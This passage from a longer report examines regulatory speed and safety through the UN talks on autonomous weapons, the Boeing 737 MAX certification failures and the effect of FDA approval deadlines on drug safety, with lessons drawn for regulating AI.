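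Singapore made a serious case for consensus at a preparatory meeting in September. According to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate argued that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build these weapons stayed out. The history of landmines supports both sides. In 1997, a group of states frustrated by the convention's weak rules negotiated a full ban on anti-personnel mines outside it. Most of the world joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

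Talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have been slow even for diplomacy. Informal expert meetings ran from 2014 to 2016, and the parties then set up a formal group of government experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group met formally for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026. In 2025 the annual meeting of the convention's parties was planned for three days but took 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

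### What the experts agreed in September

On 4 September 2026 the group adopted, by consensus, a set of "elements of an instrument". The elements describe what a lethal autonomous weapon is, confirm that the law of war applies to it, require human judgment and control to keep its use lawful, and list ways to reduce risks and keep people accountable. The parties had told the group to draft the elements without deciding whether the eventual instrument would be binding.

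The description took years because it determines which weapons any future rules would cover. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained the final version in a session that the United Nations transcribed. The description depends on what a system can do, and the group rejected proposals to base it on what the designers intended. It also depends on who picks the target. If an officer sends a drone to attack any tank it finds, the drone selects which objects to strike, so it counts as autonomous. If the officer has chosen a specific formation of tanks as the target, the description treats that case differently because a person chose the group.

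The group reached agreement by deleting parts of the text. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported passages. The final text no longer mentions design and development, ethics, or whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Article 36 reviewers rely on evidence of those last four qualities. States can still ask for that evidence, but the text contains no instruction to do so.

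Some of the remaining agreement is weaker than it looks. Before the vote, Turkey stated for the record that "must" in the text refers only to duties a state already has, and that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Other states read the same paragraphs as a first step towards a treaty.

### November: an instrument by 2028, perhaps binding

The convention's parties met from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the elements. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations, but the parties agreed only that the expert group will "elaborate" an instrument within two years. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

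The number of states that support a treaty depends on the proposal. In October, 163 backed a call in a General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews. Around 100 supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which retells a Reuters report.

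Russia objects on principle. At the September meeting, its delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, said that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and wanted each state to decide for itself how people should control them. Russia also argued that these weapons could reduce harm to civilians.

The United States was less categorical. It praised the elements and asked for a mandate of several years, with more sessions and subgroups for legal and technical questions. It said the experts had not settled how existing rules apply to the use of these weapons or when a modified weapon needs a new review. Nobody has yet answered the second question, which is the one raised by the retrained drone.

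States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons think more discussion will not help. Austria told the September meeting that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve the open issues, and Mexico and New Zealand also asked to start negotiating. Mirjana Spoljaric, head of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), had already warned in the ICRC's *Preserving human control over the use of force* that the time to regulate these weapons before they come into widespread use was "rapidly shrinking". The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and limits on the rest. It called the November outcome a missed opportunity.

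Some UN officials were hopeful and others were disappointed. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. Campaigners called the decision watered down, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner. The consensus rule will still apply in 2028, so any one party could then block a binding protocol, whatever the experts recommend.

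### Would more time help?

The extra 16 months should help the European standards. Lawmakers have already agreed that high-risk systems must be accurate, secure and open to human oversight, and the committee has to agree on how to measure those qualities. Each draft moves through known steps, so outsiders can see whether the extra time is helping. More staff and money can also speed up the work.

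Extra time helps less when governments disagree about the goal. Ten more days of expert meetings may clarify when a modified drone needs a new review, but they won't persuade a government that doesn't want to be bound. If, over the next two years, the experts settle the legal and technical questions that the United States listed and it still refuses a binding protocol, those questions were not the main obstacle.

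Military competition is an obvious explanation for the refusals, but it only partly resembles the two-lab example, in which both labs would gain from a rule that bound them equally. Russia has said that the limits are unnecessary, but it has not said that it would accept them if its rivals did. It may expect to gain from these weapons even if everyone has them, or it may doubt that anyone could check whether rivals were obeying, since the autonomous part of a drone is software that an inspector cannot see from outside. A common rule appeals to competitors only if they believe it will bind the others.

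Political agreement can also come quickly. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, states adopted two treaties on nuclear accidents within five months. Campaigners want rules on autonomous weapons before a comparable disaster, and there may still be time. According to activists cited by the Associated Press, drones that can strike on their own have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widely used.

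Delay has favoured deployment in both cases. The credit-scoring firm may sell its software without the Act's conformity assessment until December 2027, and an army may field an autonomous weapon under the existing law of war. Lawmakers could have kept the August 2026 date for the software and left firms to show for themselves that they complied. Negotiators in Geneva have no such option, and a state that blocks a new rule there keeps the freedom it already had.

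A treaty can also take a long time to come into force after states agree on its text. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland had signed by the spring of 2025, but nobody had ratified it by then. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, before it takes effect. Even then, it would not cover national defence, including autonomous weapons in war.

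## What did the Boeing 737 MAX show about hurried certification?

Aviation has long had the kind of binding rules that negotiators and standards committees are still trying to write for AI. In the United States, a manufacturer cannot sell a new airliner for passenger service until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved its design. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people on board.

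The main account of what went wrong is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) describes it as the most scathing account up to then. One party's staff may select evidence to suit their case, but much of the evidence is Boeing's own emails and test records.

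### How the FAA approves an airliner

The manufacturer and the FAA first agree on the certification basis, the list of rules that the design must meet. A new design must meet the rules in force when the manufacturer applies. A changed version of an approved aircraft can get an amended certificate instead. The manufacturer may then ask to keep using older rules for parts that the change does not affect, or where a newer rule would be impractical or add little safety.

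Engineers also carry out a hazard analysis, in which they work out what would happen if each function failed. The worse the result, the rarer the failure must be. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) gives the limit for a safety-critical function such as flight control as one failure in a billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would have one such failure about every 333 years.

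No manufacturer can prove by test flights that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, because it would take about 3 billion hours without a failure to be 95% confident. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the system's parts. Suppose a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours. A system that fails only when two independent sensors give false readings in the same hour will fail once in 10 billion hours, which is within the limit. If the system relies on one sensor, it will fail 10,000 times more often than the limit allows.

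The result depends on how severe the engineers think the failure is. If they expect pilots to notice and correct it within seconds, they can give it a lower severity rating, and one sensor may then be acceptable.

Before the FAA certifies a design, the manufacturer tests it on the ground, in simulators and in the air, and FAA pilots also fly it. Under delegated certification, the FAA authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees were called authorised representatives.

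### A rival's engines and a $400 million incentive

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 airliner with engines expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. A month later, the head of Boeing's airliner business told staff that the company would probably develop a new small aircraft rather than put new engines on the 737. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. By August Boeing had launched the MAX, an update of a design that the FAA first certified in 1967. One analyst estimated that adding new engines would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

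Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training. If the FAA required that training, Boeing would have to cut Southwest Airlines' price by at least $1 million per aircraft, or nearly $400 million in total if Southwest used all its purchase options. The chief project engineer told investigators that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective".

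The new engines were larger, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wings. This made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions, which can cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushes the nose down by moving a control surface on the tail. MCAS relied on only one of the two fuselage sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air.

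### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

In a simulator test in November 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing put the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorised representatives knew about it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots.

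In June 2013 Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to their minutes, presenting it as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed to the plan.

In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the tail surface at low speed. Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis for the stronger version. Within hours of the approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA officials who gave permission did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

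### Two crashes and a delayed grounding

The day before Lion Air flight 610 crashed in Indonesia, a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor that gave false readings. On the next flight MCAS pushed the nose down until an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut electrical power to the tail surface. They landed safely, but the captain did not record this fix in the maintenance log. On 29 October 2018 a new crew took over the aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

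In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Spread evenly over 30 years, that would be one crash every two years, so the agency may have thought it had time. On 10 March 2019 a false sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

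### How much did the schedule cause?

| Year | Decision | Reason given by the committee |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Boeing updated the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft | Competition from Airbus, time and cost |
| 2012 | Boeing cut 2,000 hours of repeat testing of the aircraft's electronics | Cost |
| 2013 | Boeing described MCAS as part of an existing system | Cost, certification work and pilot training |
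| 2013 | Boeing rejected a computer-based check on airspeed readings | Cost and the risk of simulator training |
| 2015 | Boeing kept the single sensor after an authorised representative questioned it | Faulty assumptions about the design and pilots |
| 2016 | The FAA let Boeing remove MCAS from the manual | FAA officials did not know about the redesign |

Money and the training goal explain more of these decisions than a lack of time does. The FAA certified the plane just over five years after Boeing applied, and extra months would not have revealed a simulator test that Boeing kept from the agency.

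Boeing was still under schedule pressure. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and the company gave the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, restricted stock options for keeping to the schedule. In June 2016, nine months before certification, an authorised representative raised concerns about MCAS after a test flight, and colleagues dismissed them. The deadline may have made those colleagues less willing to reopen the design, but the committee's findings do not show that they refused a fix for lack of time.

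The crashes had also cost Boeing nearly $19 billion by January 2020, almost 50 times the most it would have owed Southwest if pilots had needed the training. In the two-lab example, a lab tests carefully if the penalty for failure is large enough. But a large penalty does little if the person deciding does not know about the danger. Teal told investigators that when he approved the stronger MCAS, he did not know that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to react.

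Some causes had nothing to do with Boeing's schedule. The Lion Air aircraft had a faulty replacement sensor and an incomplete maintenance log. After the crash, the FAA closed the Florida repair firm that had rebuilt the sensor, citing poor records and procedures. Critics also blamed the pilots, although both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s.

### "The oversight activity did not reveal any noncompliances"

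Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with FAA regulations. An internal FAA review, drafted a month before the second crash, reached the same conclusion but questioned some of the assumptions behind the approval. Boeing said the rules did not require it to share the documents containing the 10-second result. The committee accepted this but called Boeing's silence inexcusable and argued for a duty to disclose. The FAA said it had lacked the data to justify grounding the MAX after the first crash.

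Boeing changed its position on the design, planning to connect MCAS to both sensors and stop it from activating repeatedly. In January 2020, it also recommended simulator training for MAX pilots.

Experts disagree about whether the FAA should have treated the MAX as a new aircraft. Boeing's application listed 201 significant changes from the previous 737, yet the FAA let Boeing leave out a modern crew-alerting system, which ranks warnings by urgency, on the grounds that it was impractical and expensive. A committee appointed by the transport secretary asked various experts whether a full new certificate would have made the MAX safer, and all of them said no. A Boeing engineer told the Senate that this was "utterly incorrect", because a new certificate would have required modern safety features. A panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions found that the process dealt well with individual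 changes but poorly with their combined effects, including effects on the crew.

### Can a regulator do without the manufacturer's staff?

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had about 24 engineers for some 1,500 authorised representatives.

Those numbers are also the best argument for delegation. To replace the representatives, the FAA would have to hire more than 60 times as many engineers as that office had, and many would know less about Boeing's aircraft than the people they replaced. Aviation authorities around the world delegate for this reason. The FAA also cites its safety record, with only one passenger death on a US airline between 2010 and 2018, but that figure excludes foreign airlines and therefore both MAX crashes.

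The danger is that the representatives work for the company they check. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents reported "undue pressure". Unions representing FAA staff warned in February 2017 that the agency was moving its engineers from checking designs before approval to auditing them afterwards, when a faulty design might already be in service.

Congress tightened the rules on delegation, but did not end it, in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and it must check a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before delegating work on critical features. The law also barred the FAA, starting two years later, from certifying any airliner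 without a modern crew-alerting system. Two more MAX versions were still uncertified by then, and Congress lifted the deadline for them on condition that Boeing add other safety improvements.

### A speed limit on the factory

In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. US accident investigators held Boeing ultimately responsible for inadequate training and oversight in its factory, according to Revill's *Boeing to Boost Monthly 737 Production Further in 2026*. In response to the accident, the FAA capped Boeing's MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. Boeing had briefly built more than 50 a month before the 2018 and 2019 crashes.

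The production cap had no end date. Boeing gave the FAA a quality plan in May 2024, and the two agreed to track six measures, including shortages of parts and hours of rework per aircraft. The FAA allowed 42 aircraft a month in October 2025, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*, although Revill dates the rise to September. In May 2026 Boeing passed a review for 47 a month. It had tested its production system at that rate, and FAA inspectors had examined the lines. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, expects further increases of five aircraft a month, about six months apart.

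It is unclear whether the FAA still formally caps 737 MAX production. AviationPros reports that the FAA lifted the cap in 2025, while The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* described output as still capped at 42 a month in May 2026. Either way, Boeing went through an FAA review before speeding up. Slow wing production is now the tighter limit and has delayed steady output at 47 a month, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. Boeing is aiming for 52 a month in 2027, as CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* reports.

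The cap gave Boeing a financial reason to fix its factory, since it had to improve quality to sell more aircraft. The cap's effect is harder to judge. Boeing built far fewer than 38 a month for much of 2024, partly because of a strike, so the cap was often not what limited production. But Ortberg says Boeing cannot reach 57 a month at its main 737 factory with its current safety and quality processes, and that it is therefore opening another production line elsewhere.

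### What carries over to AI

Some proposals would create an AI regulator modelled on the FAA. It would need a right to information as well as time, because the FAA reviewed the MAX for five years without learning what Boeing's staff had known since 2012. It would probably also have to delegate some of the review to developers, who know their models best. The EU requires less than the FAA in one respect, because the credit-scoring firm does not need a regulator's approval.

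MCAS also shows why testers should measure how people respond when a system fails. Suppose the hospital's software recommends the wrong treatment for 1 patient in 100, and its maker assumes that doctors catch 99% of the errors. Then 1 patient in 10,000 would get the wrong treatment. If tired doctors catch only half of the errors, 1 in 200 would get it.

Aviation's numerical limits are harder to copy. Levy and Perl point out that no major AI framework sets an acceptable failure rate. They propose that an authority set one and specify the conditions it covers. Testers would then estimate a system's failure rate by making many small random changes to its inputs. The method does not cover deliberate attacks, and it relies on a statistical assumption that does not hold for every system. Engineers also cannot get a low failure rate by running two copies of a model, as they can with two independent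 sensors, because both copies are likely to make the same mistake.

Even with a numerical target, a test can only check a system against its specification. Levy and Perl note that nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure of software certified under DO-178, aviation's software standard. But MCAS could crash an aircraft while working as designed, because its design relied on one sensor.

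A single limit on failure rates for all AI would make little sense. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who sees AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, whereas an aeroplane is a discrete one. A regulator could set a limit for the hospital's software, but the same limit would mean little for a chatbot that writes poems.

A cap on factory output does not carry over directly to AI either, because a developer can copy a model almost for free. An AI regulator would have to limit something else it can count, such as users or new releases, and decide which safety results would justify raising the limit.

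Frequent updates may be the biggest obstacle. The FAA took five years to certify one new version of the 737, while AI developers replace their models every few months. A regulator could review only the changes, as the FAA did, but a long series of small updates could then add up to a very different model that nobody had tested as a whole.

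## Do approval deadlines make medicines less safe?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved more than a thousand new drugs since 1950, some of them in a hurry, and researchers can look up what happened to each one afterwards. This lets them compare hurried approvals with slower ones, which they can't do with a single aircraft like the 737 MAX.

The first American drug review system had a built-in deadline. After a liquid medicine killed about 100 people in 1937, Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which made companies send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, though not that it worked. If the agency did not object within 60 days, which it could extend to 180, the company could start selling, so a drug could go on sale by default because a reviewer had fallen behind. FDA Law Blog (2025) notes that drugs from those years "were not necessarily"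 approved.

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany and Britain. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had just joined the FDA. She thought the safety data were poor and told Merrell that the application was incomplete. Each time the company resubmitted it, the 60-day review period started again. Merrell complained to her superiors. Early in 1961 Kelsey read in a British medical journal that long-term users had suffered nerve damage, and she asked for proof that the drug was safe in pregnancy.

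That November, a German doctor linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) reports that the drug harmed over 10,000 babies. The United States had 17 known cases, some caused by tablets that Merrell had given to more than 1,000 doctors for trials. The 1938 law barely regulated such trials.

In 1962, Congress changed the law to require companies to prove that a drug was both safe and effective, and to get FDA approval before selling it. The EU's 30-day rule for trials of high-risk AI systems works much like the 1938 law.

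### What a company has to prove

*Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (Chandra, Kao and colleagues, 2022) describes the three phases in which a company tests a new drug on people. Phase I trials look for a safe dose. Phase II trials are larger and test whether the drug works and what side effects it has. Phase III trials test the same things in an even larger group and usually last one to four years. The company then sends its results to the FDA, where a standard review takes ten months.

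The burden of proof is on the company, so the FDA can refuse a drug without showing that it is dangerous. The agency traditionally wants at least two well-controlled trials, which compare patients who get the drug with similar patients who do not. Chandra and colleagues cite research finding that only 50 to 60% of approvals were based on two or more such trials.

Even good trials miss rare harms. Most trials behind an approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge. If a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 5,000, there is an 82% chance that nobody in a trial of 1,000 people taking it will develop liver failure. If 500,000 people take the drug after approval, about 100 will develop it.

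Some safety problems therefore appear after approval whether or not the review was rushed. A deadline limits the time FDA officials have to check the trial results, consult outside experts and agree on the label's warnings. It doesn't shorten the trials themselves.

### A deadline paid for by the industry

From the 1970s, critics accused the FDA of taking too long to review drugs, and in the 1980s people with AIDS had urgent reasons to want faster decisions. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies would pay fees so the FDA could hire more reviewers, and the FDA would decide on nine out of ten applications by a deadline. The deadline was initially 12 months for standard drugs and six for priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatment. The standard deadline fell to ten months in 1997. Average review times dropped from 33 months in 1991 to 19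 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

The current deadline for entirely new drugs is 12 months, or eight for priority drugs, because the agency has added a two-month filing period, as Citeline's *User Fee Goal Dates* explains. A major change to an application can extend the deadline by three months.

The FDA can meet a deadline by either approving or refusing a medicine. But *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes a lopsided incentive. A missed deadline is obvious at once, and tens of millions of dollars in fees depended on the agency meeting its deadlines, whereas the harm from a poor approval is uncertain and may take years to appear.

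Carpenter and colleagues examined 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 and estimated, month by month, how likely the FDA was to approve a drug still under review. For priority drugs with a six-month deadline, approval was eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the likelihood had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. No such peak appeared before 1992. For standard drugs, approvals bunched in the 12th month under the 12-month deadline and in the 10th month under the 10-month deadline. The peak moved with the deadline, so there is little doubt that the deadline caused it.

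### Were the last-minute drugs more dangerous?

Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, had already studied this question with two medical colleagues, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, in a March 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (Harvard Gazette, 2008). They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time since the deadlines began. They counted which ones later left the market for safety reasons or gained a black-box warning, the most serious warning on an American drug label.

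The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter agreed, corrected them, added newer drugs, and said the finding still held. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* reports that of 88 drugs approved just before the deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% had a severe safety problem, compared with 5% of the 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so small errors could greatly change the gap between them. If four of the 13 had belonged in the other group, the gap would shrink from ten percentage points to about four.

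The 2012 follow-up covered 337 drugs and accounted for the disease each one treated, its novelty, its priority status, the company's experience and the year of application. The odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved just before the deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so for uncommon events they are close to the chance itself. Very few drugs are withdrawn, so the second figure is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 1.5 to 32 based on its standard error. Safety alerts were also more common for drugs approved just before the deadline, but the difference in discontinued tablets and other dosage forms could have been due to chance.

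Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, two of whom had signed the FDA's 2008 reply, dispute these results in *Time Enough for Safety*. They argue that the 2012 study still contained clear errors and left out obvious confounding variables (other differences between the drugs that could explain the result). After cleaning the data and including those variables, they found no robust or statistically significant link.

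A separate team, Nicholas Downing and colleagues, used a broader measure in a 2017 *JAMA* study, counting withdrawals, new boxed warnings and FDA safety communications. The study covered all 222 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells) that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of them had at least one of these events, but only three events were withdrawals. Medicines approved close to the deadline had 1.9 times as many events as the rest, with a range of 1.19 to 3.05. katheride reproduces the abstract in *Hot Topics* for a medical college library.

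This is the best support for Carpenter's finding, because Downing's team collected its own data and the lower end of the range is still above 1. It also suggests a smaller effect than the 6.92 for withdrawals. But the two studies cover some of the same years, so they probably include many of the same drugs.

### The deadline or the drug?

Approval dates are not random. Reviewers may approve an easy application early but need all the available time for a drug with puzzling results. That drug would be more likely to cause problems later even if the reviewers had not hurried.

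Some of the evidence fits that explanation. Downing and colleagues found that medicines reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as the others. In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (2026), Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues found that, among 260 medicines approved after October 2013, those reviewed for more than 400 days had their first safety action much sooner than the others. If longer reviews made drugs safer and nothing else differed, the medicines with longer reviews should have had fewer safety events and later first safety actions.

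Carpenter and colleagues had a partial answer. They matched drugs approved just before a deadline with similar drugs approved at other times, and with drugs approved at the same stage of review before 1992, when no deadline was near. The association remained. But matching can only account for recorded differences, and the drugs from before 1992 came from a different era of medicine.

In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff worried about having too little time at the end of a review, when the agency consults its advisory committees and settles the label. Drugs with a deadline were less likely than other drugs to go to an advisory committee. Drugs approved just before the deadline also seemed less likely to go to one, but that difference was statistically significant in only one of two models. A deadline could plausibly do harm by rushing the label, which doctors rely on to know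 who should not take the drug.

The deadlines caused the rush of approvals, but that rush has only been associated with later harm, and researchers still dispute the association. Even if the deadline caused the whole ten-percentage-point gap in the corrected 2008 figures, it would account for about nine of the 88 drugs.

Removing official deadlines might not remove the rush either. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays, and they say no formal target explains this. Drugs approved in these surges have more reported hospitalisations and deaths. *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the FDA told *The Wall Street Journal* that almost 40% of its approvals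 came in December in the years before the 1992 law, and that they had spread out since. The deadlines may therefore have replaced one large annual rush with many smaller ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading approvals over the year, or holding some of the drugs approved in busy periods for a second look before they go on sale.

### The drug lag

A slow review harms people too, but side-effect data don't count patients who die waiting for a drug. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year before the 1962 law to about 16 a year after it. He saw little sign that the law had kept many useless drugs off the market, and estimated that it cost consumers as much as a 5 to 10% tax on all their medicines. Around the same time William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, showed that many drugs reached British patients years before American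 ones, a delay people called the "drug lag".

Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and that it also fell in Britain, where the law did not yet require companies to prove effectiveness. Peltzman's comparison has the same weakness as Carpenter's, since other things changed along with the rule.

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute in Virginia, argues that strict standards deprive patients of useful treatments now and leave them with fewer new ones later. In 2008 the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues compared the benefits and harms of the 1992 law. They estimated that faster access had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that the drugs later withdrawn for safety had caused the loss of at most 56,000. If that is roughly right, the law could have done more good than harm even if Carpenter is correct about the deadlines,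 a possibility that Carpenter and colleagues accept.

### Doing steps at the same time, or leaving them out

The Covid-19 vaccines are the usual example of medicines developed quickly but carefully. Moderna injected its first volunteer in March 2020, and the FDA authorised the vaccine for emergency use that December. Moderna's main trial enrolled about 30,000 people and Pfizer and BioNTech's about 44,000, many times the number in most trials that lead to approval.

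The companies saved time by overlapping the trial phases. They started the large trials as soon as early results showed which dose to use, without the usual months of analysis and fundraising in between. Governments and companies also paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and would have thrown the doses away if the trials had failed. Pfizer could analyse its trial once 170 participants had fallen ill, which happened quickly because the virus was so widespread.

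The FDA did ask for much less safety follow-up on the Covid vaccines than it would want for an ordinary vaccine, a median of two months after the last dose. The trials also could not detect a rare heart inflammation, mainly in young men, that doctors noticed in 2021 after millions of injections. A longer trial of the same size would probably have missed it too.

The table sorts the ways of saving time by what they do to the evidence.

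| Way of saving time | Evidence when the drug goes on sale | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Build the factory before the trials finish | The same | The factory, if the drug fails |
| Overlap a large trial with a smaller one | The same | More volunteers take a drug that may fail |
| Get early advice from the FDA on trial design | Simpler trials | Senior officials' time |
| Measure tumour size instead of survival | No direct proof of benefit | Later trials may disappoint |
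| Follow patients for less time | Nothing on late effects | Unknown until later |

The third row describes the breakthrough therapy designation, which Congress created in 2012 for drugs with strong early results. Chandra and colleagues compared these drugs with similar ones, before and after the programme began. The designation shortened clinical development by 23%, with no increase in reported harmful effects per patient. Inexperienced companies benefited most, which makes sense if the programme saved time by helping companies avoid badly designed trials. One of the four researchers worked for the FDA.

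Doernberg and colleagues' findings seem to contradict this, because the FDA took its first safety action on breakthrough drugs in about a tenth of the time it took for other drugs. But the other drugs treat different and often milder diseases, and the study counted the FDA's actions rather than patients' reactions. The agency may watch breakthrough drugs more closely.

The fourth row covers accelerated approval, in which the FDA accepts a stand-in measure, such as the amount of HIV in the blood, on the understanding that proof of benefit will follow. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved this way between 2011 and 2020. Ordinary approval for the first use later went to 33 of them, and 11 had left the market for that use, although only two drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons. About 69% had some kind of safety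 action, but that includes routine new warnings, so it is not comparable with Downing's 32%. Early access may still be worth the uncertainty for a dying patient. However, an AIDS activist quoted by Carpenter and colleagues regretted helping to speed up access, because patients had received toxic drugs without good data on whether they worked.

Overlapping stages works less well for AI models tested during training than for vaccines, because a vaccine is the same substance in phase I and phase III, while the model is still changing.

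### Reviews in one to two months

In June 2025 the FDA announced a program that gives companies with a national priority voucher a decision one to two months after they file, instead of six months or more. According to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, the standards for approval have not changed. The agency's scientists still make their own recommendation and discuss it with a council of senior officials, and the usual office still makes the decision. The agency can extend the review if an application is incomplete or a factory breaks the rules.

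Part of the time saved comes from starting work before the company formally applies. Slides from an FDA meeting in February 2026 describe about 60 days of this early work, 14 to 21 days of filing and 30 to 60 days of review. Even with the early work included, the total is 15 to 20 weeks, about half the present eight-month deadline for a new priority drug.

Critics have objected more to how the programme selects drugs than to its speed. CSPI (2026), a consumer group, counted 22 vouchers, ten of them for drugs from companies that had made pricing deals with the White House. Affordability is one of the programme's official aims, so some overlap is expected. CSPI also objects that the council includes many officials who report directly to the FDA's commissioner. Jake Auchincloss, a Democratic congressman, complained that the programme was "shrouded in secrecy", according to BioSpace's *9 Months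 In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*.

By July 2026 the FDA had listed nine approvals, including a gene therapy for inherited deafness, a pill that lowers cholesterol and a higher dose of semaglutide, a drug doctors already knew well. It is much too early to judge their safety, because the median time to a first safety event in Downing's study was 4.2 years. At the rate in that study, about three of the nine will eventually have one even if the short reviews do no harm. With so few drugs, even five would not be reliable evidence of harm from the short reviews.

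### Why drug companies rarely skimp on trials

Drug companies also race each other, but they seldom compete by running worse safety trials. A common explanation is that approval and lawsuits make failure too expensive. The evidence is stronger for the effect of approval than for that of lawsuits.

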